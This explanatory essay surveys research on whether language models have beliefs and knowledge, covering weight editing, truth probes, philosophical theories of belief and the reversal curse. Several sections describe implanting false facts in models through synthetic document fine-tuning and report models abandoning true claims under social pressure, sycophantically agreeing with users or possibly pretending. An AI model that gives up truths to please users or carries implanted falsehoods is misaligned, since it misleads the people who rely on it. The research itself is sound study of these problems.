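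Their editing method treats a table of weights, W, in one of these networks as a memory. The subject produces a list of numbers k, the key, and multiplying it by W gives another list, the value, from which later layers can extract "Paris". To make the model answer "Rome", the researchers first find a value v′ that leads to that answer. They then change the weights:

W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)uᵀ

They scale the list u so that uᵀk = 1, which makes the new weights turn the key k into exactly v′. They also choose u so that its product with most other keys is small, which leaves other facts mostly unchanged.

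Such an edit can change one answer without changing the others that should follow from it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEdit, a more recent editing method, on false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim but failed to produce a coherent set of answers. The test was hard for AlphaEdit because Slocum and colleagues had to break each claim's detailed story into single-sentence edits. The result would still make sense if a model stores related facts separately. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers who traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku found it combining separately stored facts to answer a question, so changing one fact needn't change the others.

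### Probes for truth

A model could associate the Eiffel Tower with Paris without marking the statement "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as true. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell looked for such a mark by recording a model's activations on true and false statements and training a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier did well on their data, and they presented this as evidence that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying".

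This approach requires researchers to know which statements are true. Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that doesn't. They turned each question into a pair of statements, x+ with the answer "yes" and x− with the answer "no". A probe gives each statement a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the probe to minimise this loss:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term enforces consistency. If "yes" is true with probability 0.9, "no" should be true with probability 0.1, so the term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. It would also be zero for a probe that output 0.5 every time, which the second term penalises by adding the square of the smaller probability. For the pair (0.5, 0.5) the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. For (0.9, 0.2) it is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and for (1, 0) it is zero.

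The loss is also zero for (0, 1). The method can divide statements into two groups, but the loss doesn't show which group is true or whether the division has anything to do with truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair, such as being what most Westerners believe. On whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, it could do so by tracking whichever answer is more common in the training text.

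Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, tested both methods and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's data included "Paris is the capital of France" but no sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, their classifier's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly the level of guessing, once the statements contained "not", even when the training data included some other negated sentences. The classifier had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in simple positive sentences but not in negated ones.

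### Four conditions for a belief-like state

The failure led the same two philosophers to ask what a probe for belief ought to find. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state should mostly mark true claims as true, at least on subjects where the model ought to be right.
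- Coherence: the readings should fit together logically. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark its negation as false, and rewording the sentence should make no difference.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and people.
- Use: the model should rely on the state to produce its output, in the way that a believer relies on beliefs.

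Accuracy isn't enough to show that a method reads truth out of a model, because researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. They can't test it on "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" or a claim about the overall effect of minimum wages. They can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. Coherence isn't enough either, because what most people believe can be nearly as coherent as what is true.

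It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation of truth than whether it uses a representation of a disc's colour. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If its answer changes from an umbrella to a newspaper, that is evidence that it used the state. But accurate beliefs would help a model trying to deceive people as well as one trying to inform them, so it is difficult to predict how changing the state should affect the model's answers without knowing its aims.

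Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model that marked truth differently for each subject would still track truth in some way, but researchers couldn't use a probe trained on geography to find out what the model believed about medicine. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in the activations separating true from false statements about cities was different for affirmative and negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity.

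More recent results are better. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested LLMs against all four conditions, using linear probes on the main activations and on single attention heads, which move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, but coherence was only moderate. Shifting their activations along the direction found by the probe reliably changed what they did next, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked consistently across domains.

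This makes the earlier failures much weaker evidence. The old probes' training data had too little variety, so their poor results on negated sentences didn't show that the models had no general way of marking truth. Moderate coherence is still a shortcoming, because a state that gives conflicting readings for equivalent sentences is hard to treat as a belief about what those sentences mean. Some theories of belief don't require an internal state of this kind, and on those theories the four conditions are the wrong test.

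### Implanting false facts

Researchers can't easily tell from ordinary facts whether a probe tracks what is true or what the model treats as true, because the two usually agree. They can separate the two by training a model on a falsehood. If a probe then marks the falsehood as true, it can't simply be tracking the truth.

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting false claims in a model: placing a persuasive text in the system prompt, editing the weights with AlphaEdit, and synthetic document fine-tuning. In the third, an LLM writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the claim is true, and developers then train the target model on them much as in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Most experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible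 recent events, such as a golfer turning down an offer in 2022, to the statement that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

The first test was whether the model applied a claim without being asked about it directly. A model trained to accept the higher baking temperature might have to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery or estimate how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Prompting and synthetic documents did well on these tasks, except with the most absurd claims, but AlphaEdit did badly.

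The two successful methods, prompting and training on synthetic documents, differed in how well the false claims held up under pressure. Slocum and colleagues told models that their training had included something false and instructed them to answer from first principles. They also had another LLM argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often stopped asserting the claim. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept asserting it, and some produced counterarguments using details from the invented documents. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, letting the model write out more reasoning before answering didn't consistently weaken the false claims.

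The researchers then trained a probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. For both prompting and synthetic documents, it usually marked the falsehood as true and the real fact as false. This is good evidence that truth probes can follow what a model treats as true even when it is false. But the probe gave similar results for prompted claims, which models often abandoned under pressure, and for claims that they defended, so a single reading doesn't show how firmly a model holds a claim.

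In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to distinguish the false claims from the true ones. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, including some that the ordinary probe would probably have classified as true. Among the most plausible claims implanted with synthetic documents, however, they missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three out of five about earlier events. A linear probe could not distinguish the model's representations of these falsehoods from its representations of real facts.

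A probe may be able to pick out an implanted claim for reasons other than the model disbelieving it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe detected this difference. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used the same technique on several claims, including the false claim that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban. It found that training on such a narrow subject leaves traces in the model's activations, and a probe could be detecting those.

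A model may repeat and apply a claim without believing it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is hard to tell whether a model believes an implanted claim for much the same reasons that it is hard to tell whether it believes anything else. The model may be playing a role, or its answers may depend on the context. Slocum and colleagues found a clear example of answers that depend on context. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, the model could identify it as false.

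## When a stored fact or a habit of answering counts as a belief

If someone asks a chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda, it will almost certainly answer "Burundi". Its weights store something that leads to this answer, and the chatbot has a habit of giving it. Philosophers disagree about whether the stored fact, the habit or neither counts as a belief that Burundi lies south of Rwanda.

People hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call such beliefs dispositional, as opposed to occurrent judgements, which a person is actively making. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), an LLM's weights would hold the dispositional attitudes and its activations would hold the occurrent ones.

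### What three theories require

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something as being so and plays the right role, combining with other beliefs in reasoning and with desires in producing action. There is good evidence that LLMs have internal representations, but it is less clear that these play the role of beliefs. Chalmers discusses a model that researchers had edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone who believed this would. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believes the tower is in Rome can usually also name it when asked about towers in Rome, so the edit seems to have changed only a one-way link from the tower's name to the city.

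Dispositionalists hold that believing something means having a stable tendency to act as if it were true. For a chatbot, acting mostly means producing text. A chatbot that believed Burundi lay south of Rwanda would name Burundi when asked which country is on Rwanda's southern border. It would also send a bus traveller south from Kigali to reach Burundi, and object to a map with the two countries swapped. If it named Burundi but sent the traveller north, it would have a habit of answering one question, not the belief.

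Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that beliefs and desires must be attributed together. On their view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. The answer "Burundi" is therefore evidence of a belief about geography only if the chatbot aims to tell the truth. If it aimed to please the questioner, the same answer would be evidence of a belief about what the questioner wants to hear. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that producing text is too limited a kind of action to reveal beliefs and desires. They reply that a person who did nothing but send and receive text could still have both.

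These theories can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a database of all possible exchanges. Judged by its behaviour alone, it would count as a believer, but a representationalist would say that it has no states that function as beliefs. Millière and Buckner point out that LLMs do not literally work this way, because they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Still, the example shows why someone might want to look inside a system before deciding what it believes.

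### From answering questions to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that this is the wrong way to start. Nobody needs a theory of belief, or a brain scan, to find out that other people have minds. They propose to begin in the same way with what anyone can observe about ChatGPT:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If someone asks it for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells them that it is Paris.
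2. Mental features are connected. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anything that can select actions and answers to suit its goals can reason.
3. So ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans.

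The argument doesn't address consciousness or presuppose functionalism. Cappelen and Dever treat the connections in the second step as reasonable inferences, without taking a position on whether, for example, an action must by its nature involve an intention. Seeing an action is strong evidence of an intention, and only strong contrary evidence should change our minds.

A critic can challenge the first step of the argument by asking what "answers" means. In a thin sense, a pocket calculator answers the question of what 7 × 8 is. ChatGPT certainly answers questions in that sense, but this doesn't show that it knows anything, because few people would say that a calculator knows arithmetic. In a richer sense, answering means understanding what someone has asked and telling them something, and sceptics deny that anyone has observed a chatbot doing that. Cappelen and Dever argue that people who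 say ChatGPT answers questions are speaking literally and sincerely. But people can do that and still be wrong, as some users of Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple chatbot ELIZA were.

One could also reject the step from reliable answers to knowledge. Block's machine answers reliably, but most people would not say it knows anything. Cappelen and Dever can reply that its database is the sort of strong evidence that defeats the inference. But they also hold that their conclusions about ChatGPT don't depend on its inner workings. It is hard to see how they could say both, because if a database can count against knowledge, so could findings about how an LLM stores facts.

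The same connections also support the reverse argument. Someone who is surer that ChatGPT has no intentions than that it answers questions can conclude that it doesn't really answer them. The second step therefore makes it hard to attribute beliefs to ChatGPT without also attributing intentions, but it doesn't settle whether to attribute both or neither.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more cautious view, which they call modest inflationism. They treat people's willingness to say that chatbots believe things as evidence that chatbots do, though scientific findings could overturn it. They use "belief" in a lean sense taken from Fodor, to mean an internal state with the right content and causal powers, whatever else human beliefs may involve. A chatbot's apparent beliefs therefore deserve some credit unless someone can explain them away.

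### Failures and pattern matching

Grzankowski and colleagues identify two strategies for explaining away the appearance of a mind. They call the first the robustness strategy, and it has three steps:

1. If a model has some capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. The capacity is then no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, so we should be less confident that the model has it.

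If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor will suspect that the student has memorised the answers.

The usual reply is that a system's competence, meaning what it is able to do, can differ from its performance on a given occasion. For example, models have trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they process text as tokens, so their errors are weak evidence about whether they can count. People also make systematic mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say "two", although they know that it was Noah's Ark. Early or small LLMs often gave the same answer. Models have also made mistakes with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon then says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" They gave the standard solution, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, even when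 the riddle had been changed to say that the mother died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly.

The Moses example shows that people can give an answer that conflicts with a belief they still hold. We know they believe Noah took the animals onto the ark because they say so when asked, and because they notice the mistake once someone points it out. To credit a model with a belief that conflicts with its answer, we need similar evidence from its other answers. Without it, the fact that humans make mistakes too shows only that the model could have the belief despite its mistake.

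It is also hard to say which failures matter, because that depends on which human habits are essential to believing and which merely accompany it in humans. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem, and anyone using the robustness strategy has to solve it first. For example, people typically feel discomfort when evidence goes against their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of belief, a system that represented the world but never felt discomfort might not have beliefs at all. On a permissive account such as Dennett's, even a chess computer might have beliefs.

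People who use the etiological strategy appeal to the causes of a model's output rather than to the model's failures. They argue that, given how developers trained the model or how it computes its output, either we don't need beliefs to explain that output or the model can't have them.

The best-known example is the "stochastic parrots" argument, which Emily Bender and colleagues published in 2021. As Grzankowski and colleagues present it, an LLM's training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, so its text can't be based on a wish to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. On this view, readers supply the understanding when they interpret the text.

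The absence of something from the training data doesn't show that the trained model lacks it. Othello-GPT came to represent the board even though its training data contained no picture of one. A model might similarly come to represent what writers believe and want, because that helps it predict what they write. Grzankowski and colleagues note that training on people's ratings also favors models that track what people want. None of this proves that LLMs model their readers, but a description of the training data can't rule it out.

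Other versions of the strategy make the weaker claim that beliefs are superfluous, because next-token prediction already explains why the model says "Burundi". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. It is not obvious that they compete, since neuroscientists can explain a person's answer in terms of nerve cells without showing that the person didn't believe it. Nor is the explanation without beliefs clearly better, because next-token prediction would have explained "Tanzania" equally well. If the model believes that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, we can also predict which way it will send a traveller, and check whether it does.

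Cappelen and Dever call the popular form of this reasoning the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player, and a van Gogh painting is more than pigment in oil. The redescription fallacy is the same mistake applied to training. People who make it also overlook how many tasks "predicting tokens" covers. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic task.

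Etiological arguments, which appeal to how a model came to produce an output, work much better against some claims than others. If a chatbot writes that it feels sad, the many descriptions of sadness in its training text plausibly explain why, and that explanation is an alternative to its being sad. The same goes for a chatbot's statement that it believes something. People often write "I believe", so a model would produce the phrase whether or not it had beliefs. A model's statements about its own beliefs are therefore poor evidence that it has them, and how it uses the information is better evidence.

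### Beliefs that have to answer to the world

Shanahan doubts that a bare model has beliefs, partly because of how it produces its answers. He compares saying that it believes something to saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, a figure of speech that no one takes seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time. The model predicts that "Burundi" will follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", just as it predicts that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle". In his view, only people treat the first sentence as something that could be true or false. The recent results with truth probes count against this, since they suggest that some models do process true and false sentences differently and use the difference.

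Another of his reasons, which doesn't depend on what training consists of, is that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them when it meets evidence. The philosopher Grace Helton has defended a similar condition, which Goldstein and Levinstein apply to LLMs. She argues that anyone who believes something is obliged to give it up when faced with strong evidence against it, and that nobody can be obliged to do what they can't do. A model's weights stay the same however much evidence a user presents, so if Helton is right, the facts stored in them are not beliefs.

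But a model can take account of evidence within a conversation. If a user provides a document that corrects an earlier answer, the model's activations change and its later answers can change as a result, although the correction is lost when the conversation ends. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that, by Helton's standard, LLMs might have occurrent beliefs without dispositional ones. Such a model would be an odd sort of believer, because it would make judgements but its stored information would not count as beliefs.

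Shanahan thinks the word "belief" becomes a little less misleading once a system can consult outside sources and correct itself. Vision and a body could make the word more apt still, he thinks, depending on how the parts work together. Even with vision, a system that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to a kennel in the picture rather than to the dog. Shanahan wrote before software agents were common. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that run tests on their own programs and try again when the tests fail. Such an agent's statement that a program works is tested against something other than human-written text, which is much of what Shanahan asked for. It doesn't follow that the agent's statements about Burundi are tested in this way, unless it looks Burundi up.

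### Opinions that change under pressure

A believer should change their mind because of evidence, not because someone has reworded the question or asked them to be a good friend. Goldstein and Levinstein think that answers that shift for such reasons may be the most serious threat to the idea that LLMs have beliefs. The problem arises under all three theories of belief. A tendency that disappears when the wording changes is not a stable disposition. Erratic answers are hard to explain as the pursuit of goals in light of beliefs. An internal state that guides the model's behavior after one prompt but not after another doesn't seem to play the role that representationalists require.

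Moore and colleagues reworded questions, translated them and changed their format, and found that models were reasonably consistent on simple factual topics but less so on controversial ones (cited in Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026, *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*). So there is a better case that a model believes Burundi lies south of Rwanda than that it believes what it says about the effects of a minimum wage.

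Sokol and colleagues tested how models respond to pushback on five claims that people would hardly ever give up: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid, not Barcelona, is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Each conversation began with a false statement, which the model rejected, and continued for 20 turns of pressure. Some messages appealed to friendship and trust. Others raised general doubts about whether a language model can know anything, or used the model's earlier concessions against it. No message offered evidence about the claim itself.

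Every model eventually abandoned its answer, and the October models usually did so after three to eight turns. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted that Barcelona was the capital after the user had established that user and model were friends and that friends trust each other. Some of the February models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals. They pointed out the manipulation and kept to their answer even when the user threatened to leave. They gave in to philosophical arguments, first conceding that their confidence was only a product of training, then applying this to the particular claim, and finally withdrawing the claim.

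The researchers conclude that these claims don't function as core beliefs, which people keep even when they can't answer an argument against them. Someone who can't refute a sceptic, for example, still believes that they have hands. The models mostly stood by arithmetic claims while they could rebut the objections and abandoned the claims when they couldn't, which is how people treat contested opinions.

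The scoring may make the models look less steady than they are. A model failed a turn if it gave way in any one of five runs, and suspending judgement counted as giving way, so the results don't show how often a model would say that the Earth is flat. Sokol and colleagues didn't test people on the same 20 turns, and they didn't compare these claims with trivial ones that models might drop even sooner. A model could also lack core beliefs and still have other beliefs, since people would readily give up most of what they believe, such as where a friend lives.

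Even with these allowances, the results are awkward for anyone who thinks LLMs have beliefs. Helton's condition was that beliefs should respond to evidence, and these changes came without any. Training text is also about as unanimous on these claims as it is on anything. But resistance grew noticeably in a few months, and developers are working to increase it. According to Sokol and colleagues, Anthropic's documentation for the later Claude Opus 4.7 describes training data meant to make models give in less to users who push back. They argue that the important test is whether such resistance extends to kinds of pressure that the training didn't cover. Slocum's experiments give some reason to think it could, since models that had learned a false claim from thousands of documents mostly kept asserting it against an opponent.

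The models may also have been pretending when they gave way. GPT-4o's reply to one appeal for trust began by proposing to "walk together on this shared ground", then described a flat Earth with a sun like a lamp crossing a ceiling. That reads more like someone joining in a story than someone changing their mind. The prompts discouraged hypothetical answers, and the researchers excluded openly hypothetical replies, but they acknowledge that they couldn't exclude pretence that wasn't stated.

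Goldstein and Levinstein propose two ways to reconcile instability with belief. One is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs, which raises the question of what the believer is. The other is to suppose that a model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, which leads it to say different things to different users while its beliefs stay the same. The second idea is plausible in some cases, because earlier research by Sharma and colleagues, which Sokol and colleagues cite, found that models trained on human ratings tend to agree with whatever the user says, probably because raters liked agreement. On this explanation, the models in the pushback experiment said things they didn't believe. But the explanation is too convenient if no evidence could count against it, because any change of answer could then be attributed to the aim of pleasing the user.

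Sokol and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's internal representation of a claim changes when the model abandons that claim. If a reliable probe still classified "The Earth is round" as true while the model wrote that the Earth was flat, only the model's statement would have changed, not its belief. If the probe's classification changed too, that would suggest that the model's view had changed, at least for the rest of that conversation. Only representationalists have to take the result into account, but it would also help interpretationists judge whether a single set of beliefs and desires can explain the model's behaviour.

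### Attitudes without a mind

Chalmers proposes that researchers study such states by looking for generalised propositional attitudes, a broad class that includes beliefs and desires but also simpler states. They can do this without first settling whether LLMs have minds. In his example, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. It has something like a model of the world and something like a goal, though few would say that it believes or wants anything. Engineers already speak of a system's "models", "goals" and "probabilities" without implying that the system has a mind.

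He calls the search for such attitudes propositional interpretability. It requires identifying whole propositions, not just which concepts are active in a network, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It also requires finding out whether the system treats a proposition as a fact, a goal or a supposition. For example, an AI that represents a group of people as often being denied loans might be describing discrimination or aiming at it.

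Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought logger", a program that would use facts about a network's computations to list its attitudes over time. For a chess-playing system, the log might record the goal of winning, then the judgement, with credence 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log would be endless, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. A practical log would therefore record only active or important attitudes.

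Existing methods are far from achieving this. Causal tracing examines one chosen fact at a time, and the usual probes test for propositions researchers specified in advance. Chalmers sees some progress in work by Feng and colleagues, who built propositions from parts. One probe detects names in the activations, another detects countries, and a third matches the names to the countries. Together they can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. The range of possible propositions is still narrow, and most of the research concerns belief or knowledge rather than other attitudes.

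The proposal makes the dispute about minds less urgent, but if thermostats have generalised attitudes, then finding them in an LLM doesn't show that it believes things in any sense that a sceptic would deny. The interesting differences would be in how many other states the attitudes affect, how they respond to evidence, and how long they last. In the flat-Earth conversations, a log that distinguished judgements from suppositions would be especially useful, because it might show whether the model had changed its judgement or was only supposing that the Earth was flat because the user had asked it to.

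## When a model's belief counts as knowledge

Even if an LLM believes that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, it may be right only by luck. For example, it might name Burundi whenever someone asks about a small African country. The traditional way to exclude luck is to define knowledge as true belief with a justification, or good reason.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge. In a well-known case of the kind he described, John sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There happens to be one that he can't see. John has a true belief and a good reason for it, yet few people would say that he knows. Something similar could happen to a chatbot with web search. It might report a minister's resignation and cite an article whose author invented the story, when the minister really did happen to resign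 that morning.

### Five definitions turned into tests

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge for LLMs. It counts a model as believing a claim if the model has high confidence in that claim compared with the alternatives. A high probability alone is not enough, because models can give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence.

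- Coherent true belief: the claim is true, and the model believes it. The model also believes everything that follows from the claim, and nothing that implies the claim is false.
- Justified true belief: the claim is true, the model believes it, and something justifies the belief. The justification could be a sound chain of reasoning, or training text that plainly states the claim.
- Knowledge as primitive: knowledge can't be broken down into belief and other ingredients. A model knows whatever its "knowledge bank" contains.
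- Intellectual virtue: the claim is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth.
- Useful prediction: the model probably has a coherent true belief in the claim and in its relevant consequences. Occasional mistakes about those consequences don't matter.

No human meets the demand for coherence if it is taken literally. It would require anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those that nobody has proved. Researchers can only sample the consequences of a claim, and the useful-prediction test makes this easier by limiting the sample to relevant consequences. For example, if developers edit a model to place the footballer Lionel Messi at a new club, they can check whether it also updates the league he plays in and the country he lives in.

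Fierro and colleagues advise against using the primitive definition. Nobody has found a component of an LLM that stores only what the model knows, and if the "bank" is whatever the model outputs, then the model knows everything it says. Their version also doesn't require knowledge to be true, whereas Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of the idea that knowledge is primitive, holds that only truths can be known.

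The virtue definition deals with luck most directly. Linda Zagzebski, one of its defenders, imagines a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man, perhaps because someone fabricated the evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man after all. The judge aimed at the truth, but the right result came from the swap rather than from that aim. With an LLM, it is hard to find out what its answers aim at. A model might give a true answer because human raters liked answers of that kind. Fierro and colleagues suggest using a probe to see whether a model distinguishes reliable training text from unreliable text, but they regard the general problem as open. Their requirement that truthfulness be the only motive seems too strict, because a student who learns dates only to pass an exam still knows the dates.

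### What Llama-3 knows about platypuses

Fierro and colleagues applied three of the definitions to one claim, that platypuses are mammals. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and always took its most probable next token, so the answers didn't depend on sampling. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs.

If platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't, then platypuses aren't mammals. The model's answers therefore contradict one another, and it fails the test for coherent true belief.

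The model passes the test for justified true belief. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, it listed the features of mammals and noted that platypuses are warm-blooded, have fur and produce milk. It then classified them as monotremes, which it described as egg-laying mammals. The model also passes the useful-prediction test, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals and would seldom mislead anyone. The researchers did not apply the primitive or virtue definitions to this example.

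The contradiction may be only apparent. People say that birds fly even though they know penguins can't, and "mammals do not lay eggs" can be a similar loose generalisation. The model's explanation supports this reading, since it contrasts platypuses with "most other mammals". Asking whether any mammal lays eggs would have been a better test.

A model's justification is also open to doubt, because it can write a correct explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer, much as a person can make up a plausible reason afterwards. This matters more to internalists, who hold that a knower must have access to the grounds for the belief, than to reliabilists, who require only that the belief come from a process that usually produces true ones. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist standards but fail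 internalist ones, and defends the internalist standard as the hallmark of human knowledge. But that standard is demanding even for humans, since a toddler can know where her cup is without being able to give grounds for her belief.

Reliabilists have a different problem, which is how to define the process that produces a belief. The process could be "answering questions" or "answering questions about African borders", and the same model may be far more reliable at the second than at the first. Whether the model knows that Burundi lies south of Rwanda then depends partly on which process's error rate we use.

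Experts disagreed about the definitions too. For the same 2024 paper, Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. No definition had more support than intellectual virtue, which 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists accepted. Most respondents in both groups rejected the primitive definition. Asked whether LLMs know anything at present, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Larger shares of both groups, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists, thought that LLMs could know things in theory.

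These figures record opinion in 2024 among volunteers, whom the researchers recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts. They are weak evidence about whether LLMs know things, and even weaker evidence about whether current ones do. Still, it is a problem that nobody yet knows how to test whether a model meets the most popular definition.

### Instrumental knowledge and the map

Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul proposed in 2024 that LLMs have a more limited kind of knowledge, which they called instrumental. It consists of abilities to produce suitable output for particular types of task, such as summarising a document. Yildirim and Paul took success at a task as evidence that the model had learned the task's structure, and suggested that this structure might reflect real things and their causes. They contrasted instrumental knowledge with people's "worldly" knowledge, which draws on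 structured models of the world. They thought an LLM could also acquire some worldly knowledge, to the extent that its abilities came to rely on such models.

The proposal avoids the dispute about belief, since a system can have an ability without any attitude to a claim. It also makes knowledge easy to attain, and much then depends on whether LLMs have world models. Paul's January 2026 version assumes that LLMs lack world models. That is doubtful as a general claim, because Othello-GPT's representation of the board guides its predictions, although a board game is a very small world to model.

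Goddu, Noë and Thompson replied to the 2024 version in *LLMs don't know anything*. They write that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use such tools, but the tools have none. In their view, an LLM is also a tool, so if an answer about Rwanda is correct and useful, the knowledge belongs to the people who built the model or use it.

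Their other objection is that prediction can't provide an understanding of causes. Someone who sees coloured lights on a wall, always in the order green, yellow, red, can soon predict the next colour, but may have no idea that the lights come from a traffic light outside, or what would change the sequence. Goddu and colleagues argue that people get the idea of one thing making another happen by pursuing goals and watching others do so. In psychology, they point out, "instrumental knowledge" normally means this sort of knowledge, which an animal gains by learning what its own actions bring about, whereas an LLM only guesses what comes next.

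The traffic-light example shows that successful prediction needn't involve understanding, but not that a system trained to predict can't come to represent causes. Someone who also had to predict the lights during power cuts and roadworks would do better with some idea of what makes them change, and the text that LLMs learn from is full of reports of what happened when people intervened in things. Goddu and colleagues would answer that even a perfect record of other people's interventions is only something to predict from. On their view no amount of prediction is enough, so it is hard to say what an LLM could do that would count as evidence against them.

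The map comparison fits a chatbot imperfectly. A mapmaker knows the roads, and a traveller has to work out the route from the map. A chatbot's engineers may never have thought about Rwanda, and its user may know nothing about the country and doesn't work anything out. The people who know are mostly the writers of the training text, so the chatbot is more like an encyclopedia, which is still no reason to say that it knows anything. But when a model gives a correct answer that no writer had given, there may be no person who already knows it. Goddu and colleagues would then have to say that nobody knows the answer until someone reads it.

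Goddu and colleagues also argue that LLMs perform only our tasks and none of their own, and so aren't agents, let alone knowers. But many employees perform only other people's tasks at work and still know a great deal. The argument works only if LLMs do nothing at all. Goddu and colleagues make this stronger claim too, but whether it is true depends on what it takes to have goals.

### Facts learned in one direction

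*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides a simple test of the idea that someone who knows a claim also believes what follows from it. If Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for example, then Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time.

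One possible explanation for the celebrity figures is that far more has been written about Tom Cruise than about his mother, and few people who know his name would recognise hers. So Berglund and colleagues also trained models on invented facts, which let them control whether the name or the description came first. They trained GPT-3 on sentences such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 wordings that all put the description first. The model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given a description, but its accuracy was 0.1% when it was given a name and asked for the description. When the training sentences put the name first and the model was later given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

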